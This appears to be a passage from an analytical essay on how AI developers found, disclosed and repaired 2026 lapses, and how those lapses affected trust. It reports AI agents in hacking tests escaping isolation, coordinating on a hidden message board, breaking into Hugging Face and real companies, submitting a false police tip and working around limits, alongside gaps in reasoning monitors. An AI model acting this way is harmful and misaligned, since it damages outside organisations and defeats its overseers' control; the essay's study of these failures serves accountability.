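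Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act doesn't set binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The bill would replace the present unwritten system with a legal one, but a requirement that starts at release comes late for a model already helping to build its successor.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, goes further. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies. The companies couldn't remove them, which would answer Gyges's objection. The Act would also make developers liable when their models cause unintended harm to outsiders, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

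AI companies are trying to influence these laws. A draft bill that Anthropic shared with Congress leaked in October. It was a variation on the FRONTIER Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others, but it would have overridden significant parts of state law. Mowshowitz doubted that it was clearly better than passing nothing, and Calvin objected that the bill would make it extremely hard for the federal government to block a model. Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the matter better. The episode is awkward for Anthropic, which cites its support for SB 53 as evidence of sincerity, because its draft could have weakened that law or replaced parts of it.

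Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it passed, so if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would apply from the middle of 2028. At the pace METR measured, Anthropic's models would make about as much progress in those 18 months as they used to make in three years.

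## Finding, disclosing and repairing an operational lapse

An operational lapse is an accidental failure in running a company's own systems, such as a misconfigured test, a leak or a missed report. It can happen even when no policy has changed. The company needs to notice the lapse, find out how far it extends, tell the people affected and the public, and work out the cause before fixing the problem. It should then let outsiders check its account.

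The largest known case is OpenAI's. In July 2026 it was testing how well several of its models could hack, with their usual safeguards reduced. OpenAI intended the running copies of these models, called agents, to work separately and without internet access. But they found ways to communicate, got online, and on 11 July broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data, to look for answers to the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's own systems. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) says that about 1,200 agents used an improvised message board and about 700 joined the attack.

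Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how three models got into the systems of three real organisations during exercises in which a model has to find data hidden in the network of a made-up company. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but it did. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target and reached several hundred rows of its data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems ran within about an hour. It used what it learned from one of those systems to get into a security company. An unreleased research model broke into another company's application.

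### Noticing the problem

OpenAI had at least three chances to stop its models before they reached Hugging Face. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and the staff on call traced it to the message board but let the test continue. On 4 July, the agents' activity knocked out the internal service that hosted the board. OpenAI opened a security incident the next day, rebuilt the service and restarted its hacking tests.

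According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the July incident didn't know the message board existed. The rebuild happened to erase it, but by 8 July the agents had made a new one and were back online. They reached Hugging Face three days later. OpenAI noticed only on 19 July, the day agents gained administrator access to one of its own research clusters. By then Hugging Face had found and announced the intrusion.

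OpenAI already had software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. It monitored many training runs and most internal coding work, but not these tests. When OpenAI later ran the current version of the software on the records, it found that the software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

Anthropic had a similar gap because it checked only a sample of most test records, and sampling is a poor way to find rare events. The three cases it announced in July involved six runs out of 141,006. Checking a random 1% of those runs would give about a 6% chance of finding at least one of the six, and checking 10% would give a 47% chance.

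Both companies watched their hacking tests less closely than other work, which is odd because the tests involve telling a model to break into things. Staff probably assumed that nothing in a test was real. Anthropic admits that an exercise made up of fictional scenarios may appear low-risk.

OpenAI disclosed its incident on 21 July. Anthropic began its own review on 23 July only because of that disclosure, and had found all three cases by 24 July. This is a strong practical argument for disclosure, because Anthropic learned what to search for from OpenAI's announcement. METR also searched its own tests and reported at the end of August that it had no evidence of agents hacking anyone during them (METR, 2026).

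### Mistakes by people

In March 2026, Anthropic twice exposed unreleased material, and it attributed both leaks to human error. First, it misconfigured its website's publishing system, leaving close to 3,000 unpublished files open to anyone, including a draft announcement of Mythos. Anthropic closed off access after Fortune alerted it. Days later, it accidentally included about half a million lines of source code in a public release of Claude Code, which an outside security researcher noticed. Neither leak exposed a model's weights, so the harm was mostly to Anthropic's own secrets, but these were basic mistakes for a company that promises to protect its models from skilled thieves.

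xAI did worse with a warning. In 2025 one of its employees posted a key to some of its unreleased models on a public website. A firm that searches for leaked passwords warned the employee on 2 March, and the key still worked on 30 April, according to the security journalist Brian Krebs. The firm had done the detecting for free, and for 59 days nobody at xAI cancelled the key. A company needs an address for such warnings that several people read, because one employee may overlook a message or be too embarrassed to pass it on.

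### Why growing companies miss warnings

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied a far worse case in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986 because seals in one of its booster rockets failed. Engineers had found damage to seals of this type after earlier flights, but they analysed it and concluded that the risk was acceptable, and the shuttle kept flying. Over several years, they came to treat the damage as normal rather than as a fault, which Vaughan called the normalisation of deviance. She argued that the people involved were mostly following the rules, and that their schedule shaped what seemed reasonable to them.

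Vaughan's idea of "structural secrecy" fits OpenAI's three missed warnings better than habit does. She used the term for the way a large organisation scatters information among its people until nobody sees the pattern, even when nobody is hiding anything. Work continued after each warning at OpenAI, but a few weeks is a short time for a habit to form, and different people saw different warnings. One team saw the message board in May, and the people in charge in July had never heard of it. Growth makes this more likely, because a new employee who sees something strange may not know whom to tell.

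Anthropic is the better example of normalised deviance. Its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty training environments as false alarms. In earlier system cards, the company had also described milder forms of reckless behaviour by its models, and it released those models anyway. Each release may have been the right decision, but it would have made the behaviour seem more ordinary.

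All of these warnings look clearer in hindsight than they were. Suppose a tool raises 200 alerts a month and one of them is serious. Staff who dismiss every alert will be right 99.5% of the time, and on an ordinary day they will see no reason to change. Outsiders would need to know how many alerts OpenAI's staff handled in June to judge whether the decision on 27 June was careless.

Charles Perrow, another sociologist, put less weight on people's habits. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, he argued that some systems will have serious accidents however careful their staff are. In these systems, the parts interact in ways nobody expects and trouble spreads before anyone can step in, so small faults that would be harmless alone can combine into a disaster.

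OpenAI's test environments fit this description quite well. They were nominally separate, but they all relied on one internal service for installing software, and that service connected agents that OpenAI wanted to keep apart. Perrow's theory may understate the danger, because the faults in his accidents combine by chance, whereas OpenAI's agents searched for faults and told each other what they found.

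Anthropic's cases are much simpler. Neither Anthropic nor its testing partner checked for an open internet connection, and there was one. A checklist could have prevented this lapse. Perrow also warned that extra safety devices make a system more complicated and so create new ways to fail. He would probably have preferred cutting the links between environments to adding another monitor, but that is harder in a company that adds shared services every month to keep up with demand.

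### Finding how far it goes

A company that has found one case should assume there are others. Anthropic's first review covered runs in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. To save time, it used an AI agent to identify those runs, and the agent missed some. Anthropic discovered this in August while gathering records for METR. One of the missed runs contained a fourth break-in, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026.

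Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, more than 3,000 times as many as before. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that a simple scan first flagged 9.2 million records with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the four known cases again and no others as serious.

Finding the four known cases again is a useful check on the search, but four is a small sample. A search that catches only half of such cases would have a 6% chance of finding all four, and one that catches 80% would have a 41% chance. It is therefore unlikely that the search misses half or more of such cases, but quite possible that it misses one in five. The check is weaker still because Anthropic knew about the four cases when it designed the search.

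Using Claude as the reviewer is unavoidable at this scale, but Claude could mistake real events for a simulation if it relies on the model's own account. One of Anthropic's monitors made this mistake in a test on the Mythos 5 case, which it missed because of the model's written reasoning. People should read a random sample of the records that Claude clears, as well as the ones it flags.

The results of a search also depend on how serious a case has to be to count. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described a set of less serious cases. Claude had run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, reached restricted data and worked around limits on its web access. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. The September result covered only cases of similar or worse severity, so the two are consistent,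 but a reader in September could easily have concluded that there was nothing else to find.

Among the other developers, Meta announced on 5 August that one of its models had broken into another organisation's service during a test. Google DeepMind and xAI don't seem to have announced a similar case or a search for one. Anthropic had publicly encouraged other laboratories to do such a search, and a company that searched and found nothing could easily say so.

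### Telling those affected, and the public

A disclosure lag is the time between an incident, or its discovery, and telling those affected and the public. The dates for the main cases of 2026 are:

| Case | Happened | Company found it | Told those affected | Told the public | Incident to public | Discovery to public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | 21 July | 21 July | 10 days | 1 day |
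| Anthropic, three organisations | From April | 24 July | 27 July, with one still out of reach on 30 July | 30 July | 91 to 120 days for the earliest | 6 days |
| Anthropic, fourth case | January | August | By 9 September | 9 September | 221 to 251 days | 9 to 39 days |
| Anthropic, false police tip | 18 July | Unclear | 7 October | 9 October | 83 days | Unclear |

(The ranges are there because Anthropic gave only the month for some events.)

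OpenAI's delay in telling anyone outside the company is much longer, at 56 days, if counted from 26 May, when its agents first reached the internet without permission.

How quickly a company discovers an incident depends mostly on its monitoring, and how quickly it then discloses the incident depends mostly on its willingness to do so. OpenAI was faster at both, but it had little choice about disclosing, because Hugging Face had announced the break-in on 16 July and was bound to look for the culprit. The software developer Simon Willison describes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) how OpenAI learned that it was responsible. When it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen passwords, it found that Hugging Face had already done so.

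Anthropic could probably have kept quiet, because the two organisations it contacted in July hadn't noticed anything. Its disclosure after six days is therefore better evidence of candour than OpenAI's after one. That evidence isn't conclusive, because after OpenAI's announcement a leak about hidden break-ins would have been extremely damaging. Anthropic took three days, including a weekend, to notify the victims. The delay added little harm because the break-in was already months old, but a model had taken working passwords, and a phone call on the Friday would have let the victims change them sooner.

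The Philadelphia case took much longer. Anthropic had asked a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was on a police site about unsolved murders, and the model submitted a tip suggesting it might have information. Police knew nothing about it until Anthropic told them 81 days later, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), and they called the delay unacceptable. The site had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to detectives, so it did almost no harm, but that was luck, since Anthropic had no way to stop a detective from spending a week on it.

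All of these lags are biased because they leave out cases nobody has found yet. When Anthropic searched harder, it found an older case, and its longest lag roughly doubled. Ranking companies by average lag would therefore reward the ones that didn't search.

Legal deadlines may not help much with cases like these. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the unreleased model that did most of the work at OpenAI.

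The companies also differed in how much they published and when. OpenAI's first announcement came quickly but gave little detail. Fortune (2026) reported that three days later the company was promising a technical report without giving a date, and its president, Greg Brockman, was dodging journalists' questions. OpenAI gave a timeline at a security conference on 5 August and published the full report on 26 August, 36 days after the first announcement. Anthropic's first post was far more detailed, with an account of each case and what the model had written while it worked. It also included a judgement about the cause, which Anthropic had to withdraw.

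### The dispute over the cause

On 30 July, Anthropic called its three cases "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that runs a model during a test.) Anthropic reasoned that the instructions had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, and that a model that believes this is doing the assigned exercise when it attacks a realistic-looking company. Anthropic was also somewhat reassured that its newest model stopped once it realised that its target was real.

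This account had problems from the start, and some of the evidence against it was in the same post. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 wrote that the company it was attacking was real, and it continued the attack each time. Mythos 5 wrote early on that publishing its package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then concluded that it wasn't on the real internet, partly because the date on the systems was 2026.

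Five days later, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported its own incident with Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. The institute had switched on internet access deliberately, so a mistaken connection can't explain those runs.

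By 31 August, Anthropic was blaming both its security and the model's behaviour. On 9 September it withdrew the July judgement, 41 days after making it, and admitted that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's own statements about them.

In between, Anthropic had run experiments in which it restarted the models partway through the original runs and edited the evidence in front of them. If Mythos 5 had attacked because it honestly thought the internet was fake, stronger evidence that it was real should have made it stop. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but mostly kept going, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also showed individual pieces of evidence to fresh copies of Mythos 5 without the rest of the run. These copies were much more likely to recognise a real system, which suggests that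 the model's interest in finishing the task had distorted its reading of the evidence.

Anthropic calls this "biased reasoning" and uses "recklessness" for the willingness to risk harm to complete a narrow task. The details differ between models. Opus 4.7 identified its target as real but assumed that it had permission to attack. When Anthropic added hints that it didn't, the model attacked much less often. The restarts also cast doubt on the encouraging part of the July account, in which the newest model stopped its attack. The model continued attacking in most of the other runs from the same point, so its stopping may have been luck.

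The fourth case gives the misconfiguration theory more support. SecurityWeek reports that the early version of Opus 4.6 treated the systems it attacked as part of the exercise in 87% of its reasoning and raised the possibility of an unrelated victim in only 1%. It also tried repeatedly to give up after finding that it couldn't reach its target, but it had no way to end the task.

Both explanations are partly right. Anthropic still believes that none of its four cases would have happened if the tests had been properly isolated, and this is almost certainly true. But the open connection only explains how Claude could reach real companies, not why some models attacked them after seeing signs that they were real.

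How a company labels the lapse determines the remedy. If the cause is a misconfigured test, the company should check its connections and supervise its partners, but it doesn't need to change the model. If the model is at fault, the company has to change how it trains the model and look for the same tendency elsewhere, including in products it has already sold. It also can't rely on a monitor that assumes the model's stated reasoning is accurate. A company has an incentive to blame the test, since repairing a network is cheaper than retraining a model and a supplier takes part of the blame.

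Anthropic thinks these behaviours are unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is asking Claude to hack anything. In most of the October cases, Claude worked around a restriction when it couldn't complete a task. These cases were much milder than the break-ins, but they make Anthropic's view a little harder to accept, because the tendency seems related and some of them happened outside hacking exercises.

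Meta's explanation resembled Anthropic's first one. According to Moon (2026), in *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service*, Meta attributed its model's internet access to an error by the partner that ran the test. But Meta also admitted that the model "exploited a security vulnerability in a third-party service", in a statement quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026). The partner's error explains only the internet access, so Meta still has to account for the attack.

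OpenAI could less easily blame a misconfiguration, because its models had themselves defeated the barriers. Its August report identifies faults in training, testing and security. Training had sometimes rewarded models for probing the systems around them, which probably taught them to do it more. Agents also adopted goals from one another. One hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO".

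### Repairs

OpenAI's repair on 5 July failed. The security team fixed the service that had broken, removed exposed passwords and blocked one known route. It didn't know why the service had broken, so it restarted the same tests with the same models. Until a company understands an incident, it should keep the affected work paused, even if everything appears to be running again.

After the break-in, OpenAI isolated its test environments more strictly and restricted access to the model that had done most of the damage. The other model involved was GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI now requires monitoring of the written reasoning of any model at least as capable when it uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. It also wrote clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. Those rules address the failures in May and June more directly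 than any new software does.

The repairs to detection worked better than the repairs to containment. Another OpenAI model got online in September, but the monitors caught it within 15 minutes. In July, the company had taken eight days to notice the break-in at Hugging Face.

Some useful repairs take little effort. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the July test, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI is now training its models to report a broken task and stop. Anthropic's fourth case suggests that every model should also have a way to end a task, since the model in that case was trying to quit.

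Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in its incidents. It also wrote new tests for models, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%.

That is a big improvement, but 30% is still high for a test a company runs repeatedly. If the rate were the same in a real misconfigured test and each run were independent, there would be a 97% chance of at least one harmful action in ten runs. The true rate could be lower, because the newer models took harmful actions only after writing that the environment was simulated, which it was. For now, Anthropic depends mainly on its barriers and monitors. After the October cases, it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.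 This is a blunt repair, but it doesn't depend on Claude's judgement.

At xAI, a promised repair didn't prevent the next lapse. In May 2025, someone changed Grok's instructions without permission, and the chatbot began raising claims about "white genocide" in unrelated conversations. xAI responded by promising tighter reviews and a monitoring team working around the clock. Less than two months later, another change led Grok to post antisemitic messages, and xAI said the faulty code was live for 16 hours. The causes were different, so tighter reviews of the instructions might not have prevented the second lapse, but a team watching around the clock should have stopped it in much less than 16 hours.

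### Letting outsiders investigate

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, to examine what its agents had done. They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out on the same day as OpenAI's report. OpenAI removed nothing important to the researchers' conclusions other than what they noted.

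Jackson and Ford give OpenAI credit for this but consider the inquiry badly inadequate. The three researchers had six days to go through well over a thousand long records and more than a million message board entries. That is more than 55,000 entries per person per day, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read for them, although Sol had taken part in the attack. They had no access to the unreleased model behind 95% of the agents and received much of the data only near the end.

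OpenAI also limited the investigators to the period from 26 June to 13 July. The first message on the board dates from 12 May, and agents were still breaking into OpenAI's own systems on 19 July, so the investigators could look at only 18 of 69 days. The late-May sighting, the most embarrassing part for OpenAI's management, fell outside that period. OpenAI disclosed it anyway, but nobody independent has checked how the company responded.

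The written terms of Anthropic's agreement with METR look better. It runs for eight weeks, with an option to extend, and covers records from outside the period of the incidents. Employees may share confidential information with the investigators. If the eight weeks began when Anthropic announced the agreement on 9 September, they ended on 4 November. METR doesn't seem to have published any findings by early December. A thorough inquiry could easily take longer than eight weeks, and Anthropic has promised METR as much time as it needs. Until METR publishes, the main account of these four cases is Anthropic's own.

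Outsiders can check part of that account because Anthropic published the record of the Mythos 5 case. In October, the UK AI Security Institute published an independent report on its own incident alongside Anthropic's assessment. Anthropic doesn't pay the institute, so the institute can't be accused of protecting the company's sales. But it had designed the test and left the internet connected, so it was partly investigating itself.

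The Decoder reports that METR wants people investigating the root cause of an incident to be able to run every model involved, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data. For the deepest investigations, the company would also retrain a model without some of its data to see whether the behaviour disappears. Retraining would be expensive, and no developer is obliged to allow any of these steps.

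State governments can investigate a company without being invited. In August the attorney general of Alabama sent OpenAI a subpoena over the Hugging Face incident, and other states asked the company to preserve its documents. A prosecutor can demand the emails from late May that METR's investigators had no chance to see, but would probably need help from investigators like METR's to understand what the models did.

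## How lapses change trust

When a company has a lapse, outsiders have to decide whether it was unable to do better or unwilling to try. Psychologists who study trust call inability a failure of competence, and they call it a failure of integrity when someone breaks principles that others expect them to keep, for example by lying or cheating. People forgive mistakes much more easily than dishonesty, so a company's reputation depends partly on which kind of failure people think it was.

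### Experiments on broken trust

In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (2004), Kim, Ferrin and colleagues showed 200 students a video of a tax accountant's job interview. The recruiter brought up a claim that she had understated a client's income on a tax return. Some students heard that she hadn't known the tax rules well enough, and others that she had done it on purpose. She then either admitted it, apologised and promised it wouldn't happen again, or denied it and blamed office politics.

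The apology generally worked better than the denial when the accusation was about competence, and worse when it was about integrity. This pattern appeared in how honest the students thought she was, whether they would hire her and how much responsibility they would give her, but not in their ratings of her competence or their general willingness to take a risk on her.

Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to what people infer from a single act. Most people believe that a skilled accountant can make a mistake but an honest one never cheats. An apology admits the act and promises improvement. The promise matters more after a mistake, while the admission matters more after cheating.

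Suppose an observer is 80% sure that a company is trustworthy, and that in a given year a trustworthy company has a 30% chance of misconfiguring a test and an untrustworthy one has a 60% chance. A misconfigured test should lower the observer's confidence from 80% to 67%. If a trustworthy company has a 2% chance of misleading the public about an incident and an untrustworthy one has a 30% chance, a misleading account should lower that confidence from 80% to 21%. Good behaviour has a smaller effect. If trustworthy companies publish a full and accurate account 90% of the time and untrustworthy ones do so 60% of the time, such an account raises the observer's confidence only from 80% to 86%.

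In a second experiment, 444 students also read a ruling from the state accountancy board that the applicant was guilty or innocent. The original pattern held. Students also trusted her more when her answer matched the ruling, meaning that she had apologized and was found guilty or had denied the accusation and was found innocent. However, if the board found that she had cheated deliberately, students trusted her almost as much on most measures when she had lied about it as when she had confessed. Neither response fully restored trust in her.

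The participants were students judging a stranger, whereas a company has a longer record and many more people checking its story. Fuoli and colleagues report that specialists in crisis communication have generally recommended that companies apologise, but in their own study denial worked better than apology. Rhodes, Clarke and Yamaguchi summarise research on organisations that largely matches Kim and colleagues' finding that integrity failures destroy more trust and that apologies repair less of it. They add that apologies seem more sincere when companies mention changes in procedure.

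Several newer experiments have used robots. *When Robots Say No* (2025) reports that Esterwood and Robert tried apologies, denials, promises and explanations after repeated failures, and that none of them restored trust to its earlier level. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) describes evidence that repeated apologies stop working, and that trust falls more sharply when a robot breaks a promise than after simpler attempts at repair.

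Nobody seems to have run the obvious experiment on AI companies, in which people learn about an incident and then see different responses to it. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) at least included suitable questions, such as whether the creators of large language models "put safety over profits", which is about integrity, and whether they can control all versions of their AI, which is about competence. But it averaged these answers with a more general one into a single score, so the score can't show which kind of trust has changed.

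### Mistake or dishonesty?

Most of the lapses in the summer of 2026 look like failures of competence. Anthropic and its testing partner left an internet connection open, and OpenAI's staff didn't pass on a warning. People respond to a mistake by calling for stronger controls, and security experts did so after Anthropic's July disclosure, as Simmons (2026) reports in *Anthropic AI Testing Mishap Underscores Need for Stronger Operational Controls, Experts Say*.

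Anthropic's removal of its pause clause in February looks more like a failure of integrity, at least to people who had relied on the clause. The public version of its August risk report does too, because it was more reassuring than the private version. xAI broke its limit on lying by its models within a week of setting it.

The classification often depends on how the company describes the event. The accountant's tax return was the same in every version of the experiment, and only the explanation differed. When Anthropic attributed its break-ins mainly to a faulty test set-up, it placed them in the more forgivable category. It later withdrew that judgement. The error was probably honest, since Anthropic's own experiments helped overturn it. But it favoured the company, and outsiders will reasonably become suspicious if later errors do too.

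A company's response to a mistake can also make people question its integrity. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), a classification of responses to AI incidents, puts deliberate delay in the same category as denial. Breaking a promise to fix the problem is similar. Grok's second lapse in 2025 hurt xAI's credibility more than the first because xAI had by then promised to monitor the chatbot around the clock.

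### Staff

Employees know the most about a company, so their decisions to stay or leave should be informative. The best-known departure is Jacob Coxon's. He resigned as a researcher at Anthropic on 8 September 2026, accusing Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives" (Nolan, 2026). His post had more than 150 million views within two days, according to Forlini (2026), who complained that he hadn't explained what anyone should do about the danger.

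Axios' *Scoop* (2026) found that Coxon left two months before his first Anthropic shares would have vested. Leaving cost him shares in a company about to list, so it is hard to dismiss his warning as marketing. He kept his shares in OpenAI, but he was criticising that company too.

However, his resignation is weak evidence about Anthropic's conduct. He had worked there for only four months, and he told Axios that he hadn't seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He feared it would, because he thought companies under pressure to race have to cut corners. Axios called him a whistleblower, but he didn't report a breach of any rule. His worries included the recent break-ins and how often models now recognise that they are being tested.

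Anthropic replied that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. It also pointed to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which City AM described as setting out when to slow development. Since February, the policy has required slowing down only in a few situations, so it was a weaker answer to Coxon than it would have been a year earlier.

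Other people with similar fears chose differently. Newport's *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* recounts that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon that AI could kill everyone and put the chance above 10% within a decade. Hubinger stayed at Anthropic. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, also endorsed the warning and announced that he was joining the safety team at OpenAI's nonprofit, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). Someone who thinks AI is extremely dangerous may leave a developer in protest or join one to reduce the risk, so neither choice reveals much about whether they trust the company.

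Resignations also began before the summer's incidents. Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic's head of safeguards, left on 9 February, about two weeks before the company dropped its pause clause. Commentators suspected compromises on safety, but his letter warned not only of AI but of "a whole series of interconnected crises", according to NE Herald's *'World in peril'* (2026).

A few public departures from a staff of about 5,300 can't show whether employees in general have lost trust. Comparing the rates at which safety staff left before and after July would be much better evidence. The open letter calling for a way to slow AI development gives some idea of opinion among those who stayed. Of its 1,134 signatories on 28 July, 533 worked at Anthropic, about a tenth of the company. But Anthropic had endorsed the letter, so employees who signed it weren't defying the company.

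### Safety researchers

Researchers outside the companies have turned against Anthropic more clearly. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI researcher, now helps run an organisation that sets safety benchmarks for AI companies. He told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". This is second-hand, and it doesn't necessarily mean that Anthropic is the least careful. The leading company could be the greatest threat even if it takes more care than its rivals, because it may be the most likely to build a dangerous system first.

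On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It says that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and accuses the company of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning that such AI could escape human control. The signatories include the economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, three Fields Medal-winning mathematicians and a co-founder of Hugging Face. Some signatories want AI development to stop, while others want it to go faster. The Center's own newsletter reported that more than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #86*).

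The statement doesn't mention the break-ins. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) lists the Center's three charges: Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while presenting it to investors as an advantage, it dropped its commitment to pause, and it lobbied to weaken safety bills. All three are about integrity, so these critics evidently object more to what Anthropic has promised and sold than to a badly configured test.

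The charges vary in strength. Anthropic did drop its pause clause, but the statement's claim that it weakened its pledges "quietly" is unfair, since it published the new policy with its reasons. The lobbying charge fits the draft bill that leaked in October, which would have overridden parts of state law, but it leaves out Anthropic's support for California's SB 53. The charge about self-improving AI is the most serious, and Anthropic's main defence is that someone less careful would otherwise build it first. Many of the signatories are eminent in fields far from AI safety, and we can't tell from the list what share of safety researchers agree.

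Nolan reports that on the day of the listing, more than 100 people, including Coxon, protested outside Anthropic's headquarters to demand a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI without human direction.

### Customers and investors

Customers mostly kept buying. Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue each grew by almost half in the third quarter of 2026, when both companies disclosed their break-ins. Anthropic had grown much faster in the second quarter, but few companies could sustain that rate, so the slowdown doesn't suggest that customers were punishing it.

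OpenAI's sales stalled in October and November, after its second pause and further disclosures. Customers may have lost confidence or just preferred a rival's model. Anthropic's revenue for those two months would help show which, since it had disclosed similar incidents.

Customers had little reason to leave, because the models attacked outsiders during tests and no customer was among the reported victims of the July break-ins. Outsiders who are harmed can still sue, and Hiscott and Hendrycks report that AI companies now face lawsuits over losing control of their systems.

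Investors also seemed untroubled at first. Anthropic had reached a $965 billion valuation by June, before any of the break-ins became public, according to Fortune (2026). Its November offering valued it at $1.5 trillion, about 55% more. The shares closed 17% above the offer price the day after the critical statement appeared.

By the end of November, the company's value had fallen closer to $1 trillion. At $1 trillion, a share would be worth about $75 if the smaller share count is right, a tenth below the offer price, or about $55 if the larger one is, a third below. The price was already falling before the company announced its training delay, and it rose on that news, so investors don't seem to have been selling because they wanted more safety or less of it.

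### The public

Pollsters mostly ask Americans about AI in general, not about particular companies. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five recent surveys and finds that negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five, though offering a middle answer lowers the positive share. In one of them, by Pew, 52% said they were "more concerned than excited" about AI, 9% were "more excited than concerned", and 37% chose a middle answer. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reports that 64% said AI was developing "too fast" in another poll, by AP-NORC.

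Each of these figures is a single reading, so none can show the effect of a lapse. Navigator Research, a polling group, asked the same question twice. In September, 42% of Americans had a favourable view of AI and 51% an unfavourable one. By 1–5 October, the figures were 46% and 45%, according to Navigator's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026). Opinion therefore improved, with no sign of a collapse, in the weeks after OpenAI announced its second pause and disclosed more incidents. If each poll had about 1,000 respondents, the four-point rise in favourable views could easily be chance, but the six-point fall in unfavourable views probably isn't.

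Opinions of the companies themselves were already poor, which left less trust to lose. Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026) found that voters in competitive congressional districts disliked AI companies and their leaders and thought they had too much influence on politics. That polling was from the start of July, before the disclosures. YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* found that most Britons also have negative opinions of AI firms, though they like tobacco and gambling firms far less.

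In November, YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026) asked Americans about the leaders of "major AI companies". That comes closer to measuring trust in the companies, but it groups the leader of a company that disclosed a break-in with the leader of one that didn't. A useful poll would name each company and ask separately about its competence and honesty every month.

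### Governments

When regulators lose trust in companies, they can demand information they used to let the companies volunteer. The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, judged as insufficient the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered about the break-ins. It then formally asked both companies for information on security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report.

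The Commission is preparing formal investigations, which could open in December or slip to January, according to unnamed people cited by Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. Officially, the Commission has said only that it is assessing the companies' replies. It also wanted to know whether the models had attacked any EU-based organisations.

The AI Act exempts research, and both companies' incidents happened during tests. The people who spoke about the plans think the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, but lawyers dispute this (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). If the lawyers are right, the Commission may have lost trust in the companies without being able to penalise them for the incidents.

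Representative Greg Casar and other members of Congress wrote to Anthropic on 10 August to ask about its break-ins. Casar (2026) called the company's reply "insufficient" and complained that it hadn't released the logs or fully answered most of the questions. One question was how often in the past year a model in internal use had acted outside its permitted environment. He also asked Anthropic to match the depth of OpenAI's technical report, which had come out a week earlier.

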